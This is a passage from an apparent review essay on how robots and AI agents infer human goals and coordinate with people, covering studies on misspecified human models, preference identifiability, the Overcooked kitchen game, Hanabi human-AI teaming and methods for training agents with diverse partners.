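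Some of the teachers weren't teaching, or didn't teach in the way the model predicted, which explains part of the gap. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of the people in the pedagogic condition better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify. The participants also thought they were teaching a person, and people may teach a machine differently.

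### Better prediction, worse inference

A natural remedy is to fit the human model more closely to the data. Milli and Dragan tried this by modeling each action as coming from the pedagogic model with some probability and from the literal model otherwise. The mixture predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the robot that used it inferred the reward no better.

They also give a small numerical example in which the more predictive model is the worse one for inference. Here it is with drinks in place of their abstract symbols. A robot has records of nine occasions on which it knows what a person wanted and what she reached for, and two candidate models:

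| Goal | Recorded actions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | teapot 2, kettle 1 | teapot 2/3, kettle 1/3 | teapot 2/3, kettle 1/3 |
| Coffee | kettle 2, grinder 4 | kettle 1/3, grinder 2/3 | kettle 2/3, grinder 1/3 |

Model A matches the frequencies exactly, and the records are four times as probable under it as under Model B. But the choice of model affects the robot's inference about her goal only when she reaches for the kettle, because the teapot and the grinder each reveal the goal under either model. If the robot considers tea and coffee equally likely beforehand, it still does under Model A when she reaches for the kettle. Under Model B, it considers coffee twice as likely as tea, and coffee is her goal on two of the three occasions. The robot therefore assigns the full list of true goals a probability of 1/8 (0.125) with Model A and 4/27 (about 0.148) with Model B.

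The example depends on a second error, the equal prior. She wanted coffee on six of the nine occasions, and Model B's mistake happens to compensate for the incorrect prior. With a prior of two to one for coffee, Model A scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model B scores 16/125 (0.128). This makes the result less paradoxical, but it is still a problem for developers, because fixing one error in a robot's assumptions may expose another.

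### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that a small error in a robot's model of a human can lead it to infer a very wrong goal, and that extra assumptions prevent this. The robot picks the goal that makes the human's recorded actions most likely. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

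Their negative result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every goal, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet for this person, the robot's squared error about θ is more than half the largest possible.

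One of their examples shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and she is rewarded for high numbers when θ is high and for low numbers when θ is low. The robot sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose she behaves exactly as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she wildly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. Then θ could be almost 0 even though she picked 1. The interval can be narrow enough to keep the divergence between the model and her behavior below any tolerance. But she would then hardly ever pick a number inside it, so this failure requires very unlikely data as well as a wrong model.

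The positive result rules out such cases by assumption. Let θ\* be the true goal, θ̃ the inferred goal, and K(θ) the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for goal θ. The average is over the states that the person visits. Then, on average over datasets,

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · K(θ\*)

With plenty of data, the robot picks the θ̃ that minimises K. The main assumption, strong log-concavity, means that K curves upwards at a rate of at least c in every direction. Moving from θ̃ to θ\* must therefore raise K by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². Since K(θ̃) can't be negative, K(θ\*) is at least that large, which gives the bound. If c is small, behaviour reveals little about the goal and the bound is weak.

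Roughly, log-concavity requires that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises doesn't become attractive again at higher values of θ. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a three-by-three grid can violate this condition. Going up from the middle square is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They also assume that the data identify one true θ. The bound limits the error in θ, not the harm that the error causes, and even a small error may cause a lot of harm when a robot uses its inferred reward in a new environment.

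In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards, while the robot assumed that they were close to optimal. The error in the reward the robot inferred grew more slowly than the error in its model of the person. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, the robot had to infer where the landing pad was. Ten people played, and many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate these players, then shifted the robot's model of the human step by step from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model shifted.

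This fits poorly with Milli and Dragan's finding that a more predictive model didn't help, but the two tests differ. In *Lunar Lander*, the clone stood in for the true human, so the robot's model moved directly towards the truth. The clone also averaged over all ten players, which removed the individual differences that had hurt the pedagogic robot. Milli and Dragan's mixture model predicted real people better but was still wrong about them in unknown ways, and a developer is more likely to have a model like that.

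### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

The usual compromise between a perfect expert and an erratic human is Boltzmann rationality, or noisily optimal choice:

P(h | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, h; θ))

Q is the value of the action to the person, and β sets how reliably she picks good actions. She chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect choice as β grows. Under this model, mistakes are random and those that lose more value are rarer, whereas real biases are often systematic.

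In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, including optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. A robot then inferred their rewards from their behaviour, using either the correct model of the bias or the assumption of Boltzmann rationality. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior.

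In one of their grids, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one further away. A Boltzmann robot assumes she weighed both, so it concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one. Seeing her make the same choice again strengthens this mistaken conclusion.

However, approximate models often helped. A robot whose model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In one test, the robot still did clearly better when it modeled the person as discounting later rewards too steeply, although she was planning only a few steps ahead.

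Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality would. In a driving simulation, the robot had to infer which of four preferences a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whatever they preferred, so the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they didn't. The robot typically raised its probability for these drivers' true preference from 25% to about 50%.

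Chan and colleagues simulated all of these people, so they could give the robot the correct model. With that caveat, the results suggest that users' irrationality is less of a problem than a robot's wrong beliefs about how they are irrational.

### Planning for a human who isn't rational

The original theory of assistance games assumed a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that solving a POMDP yields the best pair of policies. In this POMDP, an imaginary coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible goal. They conceded that nobody can program a real person with such a rule. The number of rules also grows exponentially with the number of goals. With three human actions and six recipes as the possible goals, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules to consider at every step.

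Malik and colleagues avoided searching through the rules by planning backwards from the end of the game. When their program considers a human action, it has already computed how the robot would respond. Because the human knows her goal, the program can calculate each action's value to her and keep only the best. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the planning time from 394 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

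The same calculation works when the human is imperfect. Instead of assuming that she takes the best action, the program can use any known rule that turns the values of her actions into probabilities, such as Boltzmann rationality. A developer still has to supply that rule, and if it is wrong, the robot's policy is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The program also calculates the value of each human action from the robot's actual plan. This assumes that the person, even if she chooses badly, knows how the robot would respond to everything she might do, which someone using an assistant for the first time doesn't know.

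The solutions can rely heavily on this knowledge. In one version of the cooking game, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting makes no progress by itself, but the robot infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes if she had wanted soup. If a real cook paused to find a knife, the robot would draw the same conclusion, even though she hadn't meant to signal anything.

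Malik and colleagues tested mismatches in simulation with four recipes. "Teaching" humans chose their actions with the robot's inferences in mind, and "solo" humans acted as if they were alone. Either could be rational or noisy (Boltzmann-rational). The table gives the share of games in which the pair made the right recipe:

| Actual human | Robot expects teaching, rational | Robot expects teaching, noisy | Robot expects solo, rational | Robot expects solo, noisy |
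|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaching, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Solo, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Solo, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behaviour mattered more here than the robot's model of it. A robot that modelled the human as a rational solo human never failed with a rational teacher, so in a game this small, a good teacher can make up for a wrong model. A matching model helped most with the noisy solo human, raising success from 36–41% to 48%. Some smaller differences are probably noise, since a robot with a matching model shouldn't do worse on average than one without.

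In a pilot study with broadly similar results, 12 people cooked with one robot that expected them to teach it and one that didn't. The robot that expected teaching did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), but it did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. It was also an easier test of the pedagogic assumption than Milli and Dragan's, because the experimenters told participants which robot expected to be taught.

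### Can a robot learn the human model from behaviour?

A robot that tries to learn the human model along with the goal can't separate the two from behaviour alone, however much of it the robot sees. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

We can describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. It corresponds to the human model in an assistance game. A planner p and a reward r fit the observed policy π if p(r) = π. For any policy π and any reward r, some planner makes them fit, because we can choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

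Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning. She may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes. She may hate coffee and always fail to avoid it. Or she may not care either way and drink it from habit. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour every morning, so watching her for longer can't show which is true, even though each calls for very different help.

This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data can't single out the true answer. It limits what a robot can achieve if it assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it hasn't ruled out. Regret is the difference between what the robot achieves and the best it could have achieved.

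Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that fit π can be used to compute π with a short extra step, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a short program can also turn π into one of three degenerate pairs:

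- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- the same planner and reward with both signs reversed, so that the person always picks what she likes least

These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. The paper argues that a realistic account of a person is more complex, since it has to specify her biases separately from her wishes. Even if the robot found that account, reversing both signs would give a similarly complex one in which she wants the exact opposite. The argument depends on measuring program length in a reasonable computer language, because someone could devise a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

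The theorem limits Hong and colleagues' reassuring result, which assumes that the human model is roughly right and that the data identify the goal. The *Lunar Lander* players crashed short of the pad because they misjudged gravity, but their flights are also consistent with excellent pilots who wanted to crash there.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a developer has to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. People evidently share many of these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A modest assumption, such as "people usually do better than chance at getting what they want", rules out the possibility that a person always picks what she likes least. It doesn't rule out the possibility that she wants exactly what she does, mistakes included. To rule that out, the robot also needs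 some idea of what people tend to want.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn biases with assumptions of this kind. They used demonstrations from many similar tasks, hoping that the same biases would appear in all of them. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues report that the method had only a very limited advantage over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact algorithm. If they are right, the small gain was due partly to the tools of 2019 and partly to the problem itself. Chan and colleagues' own simulations suggest that a correct model of the human would have gained much more.

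Identifiability affects the two uses of the human model differently. A robot that watches a person for long enough can learn to forecast what she will do without knowing why. To learn the likelihood, it needs examples of behaviour paired with the goal behind it. Experimenters can get these by assigning the goals, as Ho and colleagues did when they paid people for points on a grid. Such examples are much harder to get for goals that people bring with them. Asking people what they want also requires assumptions, because their answers are behaviour too, and the robot has to assume something about how honestly and accurately they report their wishes. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason for using simulated people. If experimenters are wrong about which biases affect their subjects' actions and reports, they will record the wrong goals and have no way to notice.

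## Experiments pairing self-play agents with people

The goal in the kitchen game is known in advance, so an agent only has to coordinate with its partner. In 2019, it wasn't obvious that self-play agents would do this badly, because teams of people and such agents had done well in *Dota* and in a version of Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the agents' individual skill had helped those teams, so they built kitchens in which skill alone wouldn't be enough.

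### One clone for training, another for testing

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game lasted about 1,200 timesteps, three times as long as the later test games. After discarding incomplete and very low-scoring games, they kept 76, ranging from 12 in the Forced Coordination layout to 17 in Asymmetric Advantages.

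The researchers divided each kitchen's games at random into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone served as a training partner, and the other, called the proxy human, took the place of a person in the tests. Without this split, an agent could have scored well just by exploiting the quirks of the clone it had trained with.

The test was still generous, because the same method produced both clones from the same pool of games. Carroll and colleagues concede that the training clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. The clones also varied in quality. In the first three kitchens, two copies of a clone usually scored about as much as an average pair of people, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much less.

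The researchers compared six kinds of agent, plus a gold standard that had access to the proxy human:

| Agent | How it works | Result with the proxy human |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Learns with copies of itself | Far below its score with a copy |
| Population-based | Learns in a group of three agents | Far below its score within the group |
| Imitation | Acts as the training clone would | Usually between the self-play and clone-trained agents |
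| Clone-trained | Learns with the training clone as its partner | Better than self-play and population-based agents |
| Joint planner | Plans the best moves for both cooks | Far below the gold standard |
| Clone-based planner | Plans its own moves, using the clone to predict its partner | Often stuck in loops |
| Gold standard | Learns or plans with the proxy human itself | The reference score |

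The clone-trained agent also began with self-play, because when Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a competent clone from the start, it usually let the clone earn the points and never learned to cook well. They had the agent play with a copy of itself first, then gradually replaced the copy with the clone. Forced Coordination didn't need this step, because an idle agent earns nothing there.

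### Separating human error from coordination failure

A self-play agent would probably score less with the proxy human than with a copy of itself even if it coordinated perfectly, because the proxy is a worse cook. The gold standard shows how much of the drop the agent could have avoided. Let S be the self-play agent, H the proxy human and G the gold-standard agent, and let U be the score of a pair. Then

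U(S, S) − U(H, S) = [U(S, S) − U(H, G)] + [U(H, G) − U(H, S)]

The first bracket is the performance lost by having a weaker partner. The second is the loss from not knowing how to work with that partner, which Carroll and colleagues found was large. Self-play and population-based agents struggled even to match the imitation agent, which did what the clone would do without trying to find a best response.

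The clone-trained agent came closer to the gold standard. The remaining gap is an estimate of U(H, R\*) − U(H, R̂), the loss in the theoretical argument from responding to a slightly wrong human model. It is only an estimate because reinforcement learning doesn't always find the best response. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, a team with the simulated human even beat a team of two AI agents, which suggests that the human's role was hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

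### How a slightly wrong model stopped the planner

The planners searched for good sequences of moves instead of learning by trial and error. The search took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could use it in only two kitchens. They ran it for 100 timesteps and multiplied the scores by four.

The joint planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, made its first move, then planned again after observing its partner's move. This let it adjust to unexpected moves, but it still made each new plan as if its partner would play perfectly. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored higher than the reinforcement-learning agents did when paired with copies of themselves. With the proxy human, its score fell far below the gold standard, largely because it planned for a partner who moved much faster than people do.

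Giving the planner the proxy's exact policy fixed most of this, but giving it the training clone instead made matters much worse, even though the two clones came from the same kind of data. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had the planner and the simulated humans always take their most likely action. Suppose the planner steps left to let its partner pass, but the partner steps left too, and then both step back. The kitchen is now back to its earlier state, so both repeat the same moves. Loops like this often lasted for the rest of the game and left the pair with little or no reward.

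So an error that looks small when measured one action at a time can still ruin the score. The loss bound allows for this because it depends on errors in payoffs, not in predicted actions. A real person would soon try something else, though, and a little randomness would have broken many of the loops. The clone-trained agent had a less predictable partner in training and didn't fail this way, although Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that practice in a wider variety of situations might explain part of its advantage.

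### Sixty people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 for the user study, again on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent: self-play, population-based or clone-trained.

The clone-trained agents did best overall. Scores differed significantly between the types of agent (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the clone-trained agents scored higher than the self-play agents (p = .01) and the population-based ones (p < .01). They beat both in three kitchens and were about level with the better of them in the other two. In some cases they also did significantly better than pairs of people.

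Carroll and colleagues think the results varied because the clones and the training varied. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of a person, so an agent trained with it still had the wrong expectations. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner.

The failures looked like those in simulation. Self-play agents waited at one pot or kept to one direction round the loop. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation. On the loop, it led when carrying a dish to collect a soup, taking the shorter route even if someone was in the way, but it tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions.

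Carroll and colleagues describe these observations as speculative, but they tested the explanation behind them. Using the recorded games between people and agents, they measured how well each agent's own policy predicted the person's next action. The self-play and population-based policies predicted poorly, while the clones did decently. This fits the idea that self-play agents fail because they act as if their partner will play like them. Encouragingly, the clones could predict the actions of people playing with an AI agent, even though they had learned from games between two people.

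### How firm is the result?

The advantage of training with a clone was smaller with people than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because people adapted to the agents. If so, the adaptation mainly helped the self-play agents, which had the strangest habits. In Cramped Room, for example, these agents kept trying to deliver soup by one route even when the person was blocking it, and people learned to keep clear.

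That explanation is plausible, but the user study and the reported simulations used different versions of the agents. After the study, the researchers improved the agents' training settings and updated the simulation results, but they didn't repeat the study with people. We therefore can't tell how much of the smaller advantage came from human adaptation.

The statistical result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games after inspecting the data by hand. Some were incomplete or had a player who did nothing, but in many the person seemed to be testing the agent, for instance by getting in its way. With these games included, the difference from self-play just missed significance (p = .06), while the difference from population-based training remained significant. The overall effect was also weaker (F(2,250) = 4.10). Carroll and colleagues report this as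 p < .01, but that F statistic corresponds to a p of about .018.

Removing these games makes sense if the question is how well an agent works with someone who is trying to cook. But people also test the limits of real assistants, so an agent that handles only cooperative partners has a serious weakness.

The test also seems to treat every game as a separate observation, since it has 224 residual degrees of freedom but only 60 participants. A quick player is likely to be quick in all five kitchens, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. One reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper noticed that the error bars were clearly separate in only two kitchens. Another raised the possibility of learning effects, because everyone played the kitchens in the same order. This order was the same for all three kinds of agent, so it doesn't obviously favour one of them. But it makes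 differences between kitchens hard to interpret, because people had already spent four games getting used to their agent when they reached the last kitchen.

The simulations are therefore strong evidence that self-play agents coordinate badly with partners who play like the recorded people, and the user study is weaker evidence that they also coordinate badly with real people. The clone didn't adapt, so neither shows how well an agent could do with a human model that did. The test games were also short. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, a 2025 paper on agents that adjust to unfamiliar partners, notes that many studies in this kitchen use games of 400 or 600 timesteps. Its own games last 2,400 timesteps, partly to compare how well agents adapt during a game.

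### Hanabi: the scores

Hanabi is a harder test of conventions than the kitchen game because players depend on a limited supply of hints. A team earns up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order, and three wrong plays end the game.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published results for two-player games. SAD+AUX, an agent trained by self-play, averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 9.2 with people. Agents trained with Other-Play, a method designed to keep them from settling on private conventions, averaged 24.1 with each other and 15.8 with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 points for pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website.

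Tests with unfamiliar AI partners would have missed most of this difference, since SAD+AUX averaged 21.1 points with them and Other-Play averaged 22.5. This comparison is tentative because different researchers tested the agents under different conditions, and the tests with people were small. Each person played one game with each agent, and the experiment used only two deck arrangements.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own study with 29 people. Each person played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules based partly on common human conventions. The researchers varied which agent came first and didn't tell the players which one they were playing with. They expected Other-Play to do better because its designers, unlike SmartBot's, had built it for unfamiliar partners.

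Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = .709), but 29 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Scores were significantly higher in the second set of games than in the first, probably because the players were learning. Individual results varied widely. One player's three-game total, out of a possible 75, was 57 points higher with SmartBot than with Other-Play. The four players with the next largest differences all did better with Other-Play.

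### Hanabi: what people said about their partners

The ratings were much less balanced. After both sets of games, players compared the two agents on eight questions. They preferred SmartBot on seven, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better Hanabi player. They were split only on which agent demanded more mental effort. Comments suggest that some players found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to work with it. One player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after Other-Play ignored several hints.

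Even players who did very well with Other-Play didn't like it. Three people reached 24 points with it in at least one game, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

Most of the hostility came from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 on a seven-point scale gave Other-Play much lower ratings than the 10 less experienced players, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. Experienced players also tend to agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, whereas Other-Play is designed for a partner that has prepared in the same way. Some Other-Play agents also still use private conventions, such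 as a colour hint that tells their partner to discard the fifth card.

The experiment shows that players can like one partner and dislike another even when they score equally well with both. It did not test ordinary self-play, and it included only one learned agent and one handwritten agent, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds in general.

### How closely do ratings follow scores?

A larger study also found a gap between scores and ratings, but it does not support the idea that people dislike learned agents as such. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) asked 241 people to play Hanabi, each with two of eight agents. They played four games with each agent, and only the last three counted. Players earned a dollar for every point of their average score. The researchers added up each player's answers to six questions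 about teamwork, trust and predictability.

The correlation between a team's score and this teamwork rating was only 0.35. Excluding a bot that played at random, which was easy to dislike and lose with, lowered the correlation to 0.20, which means that scores account for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The underlying connection may be stronger, because three games of Hanabi are a noisy measure of how well a team plays and people use rating scales differently.

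Scores from games between AI agents sometimes predicted people's ratings of an agent slightly better than its scores with people did. With the random bot included, the correlation with an agent's rating was 0.45 for its average score with a copy of itself and 0.37 for its average score with unrelated AI agents. Without that bot, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.05, and the second was no longer significant. Scores with separately trained agents of the same type had a slightly higher correlation (0.23), but only the learned agents had such scores. The two agents that scored best with unrelated AI partners, Other-Play and a similar agent called Any-Play, got low ratings from people.

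Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a form of reinforcement learning that starts from what hints literally reveal about the cards, not from private conventions. These agents also scored very well when playing with copies of themselves. So a learned agent can be both skilled and popular, at least when people can make sense of what it does. The larger study weakens the earlier result, because Other-Play and SmartBot received similar ratings. The stronger preference for SmartBot in 2021 may be due to that group's high share of experienced players.

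People reacted badly to moves that looked obviously wrong. Players could click a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. Of the clicks that followed an agent playing a card, 43% came after it played one already known to be unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower an agent's rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. That estimate is shaky because the agents differed in many other ways and because it extends beyond the data: apart from the random bot, no agent made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of its moves.

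Some moves that look wrong may be good ones that a person hasn't understood. If an agent can't explain its moves, as in Hanabi, training it to avoid these could improve its ratings while lowering its scores. Language-model assistants, however, can explain what they do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already leans towards ratings, and the Hanabi results give some reason to measure users' success as well, since people's opinion of a partner is a poor substitute for the team's result. The results also suggest that people care about more than task success. An expert who finds an assistant so frustrating that they stop using it won't benefit from its high test scores.

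Neither measure shows how the partners divided the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues argue in *Who is Helping Whom?* that studies of human-AI teams concentrate on task performance and ignore how the partners work together, and that surveys give only limited insight into the quality of cooperation. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running such experiments, reports that people playing the kitchen game with an AI agent increasingly took over delivering the dishes and left the onions to the agent, with no visible change in the pair's score.

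## Experiments training partners with little or no human data

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training with a partner cloned from human play may have helped only because the clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent practices in more kinds of situations. If so, developers need varied training partners but don't need data from people.

Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet agents trained that way failed in much the same way as self-play agents. That was a weak test, because each population had only three agents. The joint planner is better evidence, since it still did badly with the proxy human even though no situation was unfamiliar to it. As a further test, the researchers proposed training a single agent by self-play in many different kitchens.

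### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

Two agents can fail to coordinate even when they don't disagree about anything. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button she chooses. But a Bob trained by self-play sees only the bulbs for the favourite button of the Alice he trained with, and he fails with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random guesses perfectly with all of them.

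To find out how much of the trouble in the kitchen game is of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten with varied starting points. For the second group, they repeatedly let the agents play in every pairing, saved every tenth situation, and started later training games from those situations. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they couldn't develop a shared convention. The table gives average scores with a copy and with the other agents in the same group:

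| Kitchen | Usual training, with a copy | Usual training, with others | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures come from unfamiliar situations and that the kitchen game is therefore a poor test of coordination. The results in Forced Coordination fit this conclusion well, but in Coordination Ring, agents with varied starts still lost 71 points when they played with a stranger, down from 118. Two directions of travel work equally well in that kitchen, so clashing conventions may explain much of the remaining loss.

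Scores between AI agents can also hide faults that the agents share, because agents with the same odd habit work well together. In Asymmetric Advantages there was no gap, yet this was the kitchen where the 2019 agents waited at the top pot while people filled the bottom one. Gessler and colleagues also played with the 2019 agents and found that even in Cramped Room a person could stall them by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. The clone-trained agents had similar trouble, so training with a clone hadn't given them enough variety either.

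### Fictitious co-play

In 2021, a team at DeepMind reported that varied artificial partners could prepare an agent for people better than a human clone did. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their method fictitious co-play. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their networks, but that is enough for them to settle on different conventions.
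2. Keep three copies of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners with different levels of skill, at no extra training cost.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with one drawn at random for each game. The partners can't change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The new agent's policy R therefore maximises the average of U(P, R) over all the partners P in the pool. The pool replaces the human model Ĥ, although it was built without observing any humans. The agent also has a memory, so it can adapt to its partner's actions during a game.

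The half-trained and untrained copies were essential. With a proxy human, the agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the pool included these copies and 4.7 when it contained only finished agents. With a partner who moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Enlarging the pool beyond 32 agents made little difference.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agents (p < .001 for each). People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047). The clone-trained agent again beat self-play.

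The recorded games suggest why training with varied partners helped. People often stood still, which a fully trained self-play agent hardly ever does, but the untrained partners in the pool had prepared the new agent for this. The new agent also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

This is good evidence against the idea that an agent has to train with a human-like partner, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair to human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and divided them between the training clone and the proxy human, whereas Carroll and colleagues had at least 12. Strouse and colleagues also used human data indirectly when they chose the size of the pool by testing agents with the proxy human.

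Training with varied partners may also help partly because some of them happen to resemble people. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a method that pushes the agents in the training pool towards different conventions. In Coordination Ring, the 25 human participants followed a mixture of conventions, and the new agent was the only one to score higher with them than an expert human partner did (p = .045). The researchers credit this to the agent having discovered several human-like conventions and being able to cope when people departed from them.

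Strouse and colleagues point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't teach an agent to infer what people prefer. An assistant trained this way would be ready for quick users, slow users and users with unusual habits, but it would still treat them all as wanting the same thing.

### The cook who wants tomato soup

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns points faster. When Yu and colleagues ran fictitious co-play there, every partner in the pool learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the agent. If a person who dislikes onions starts filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent adds an onion, which makes the soup worthless.

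More partners of the same kind wouldn't have helped. They could differ in skill and conventions, but they were all trying to maximise the same score, and making tomato soup is a poor way to do that.

The remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives the training partners wishes of their own. The researchers list events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and assign each a random weight. The partner's hidden reward is

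R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

where φᵢ records whether event i has just happened and wᵢ is its weight. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch tomatoes even when that costs points. For each set of weights, the researchers train a pair in which the partner maximises its hidden reward while the other cook maximises the ordinary game score. They discard partners that behave too much alike and add others trained on the ordinary score, then train a new agent with the whole pool.

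Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a sensible choice for the partner. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because a partner who doesn't care what happens has no reason to play differently. So the proof doesn't guarantee that random weights will produce the preferences real people have. Whether they do depends on the list of events, which someone who knows the game has to write.

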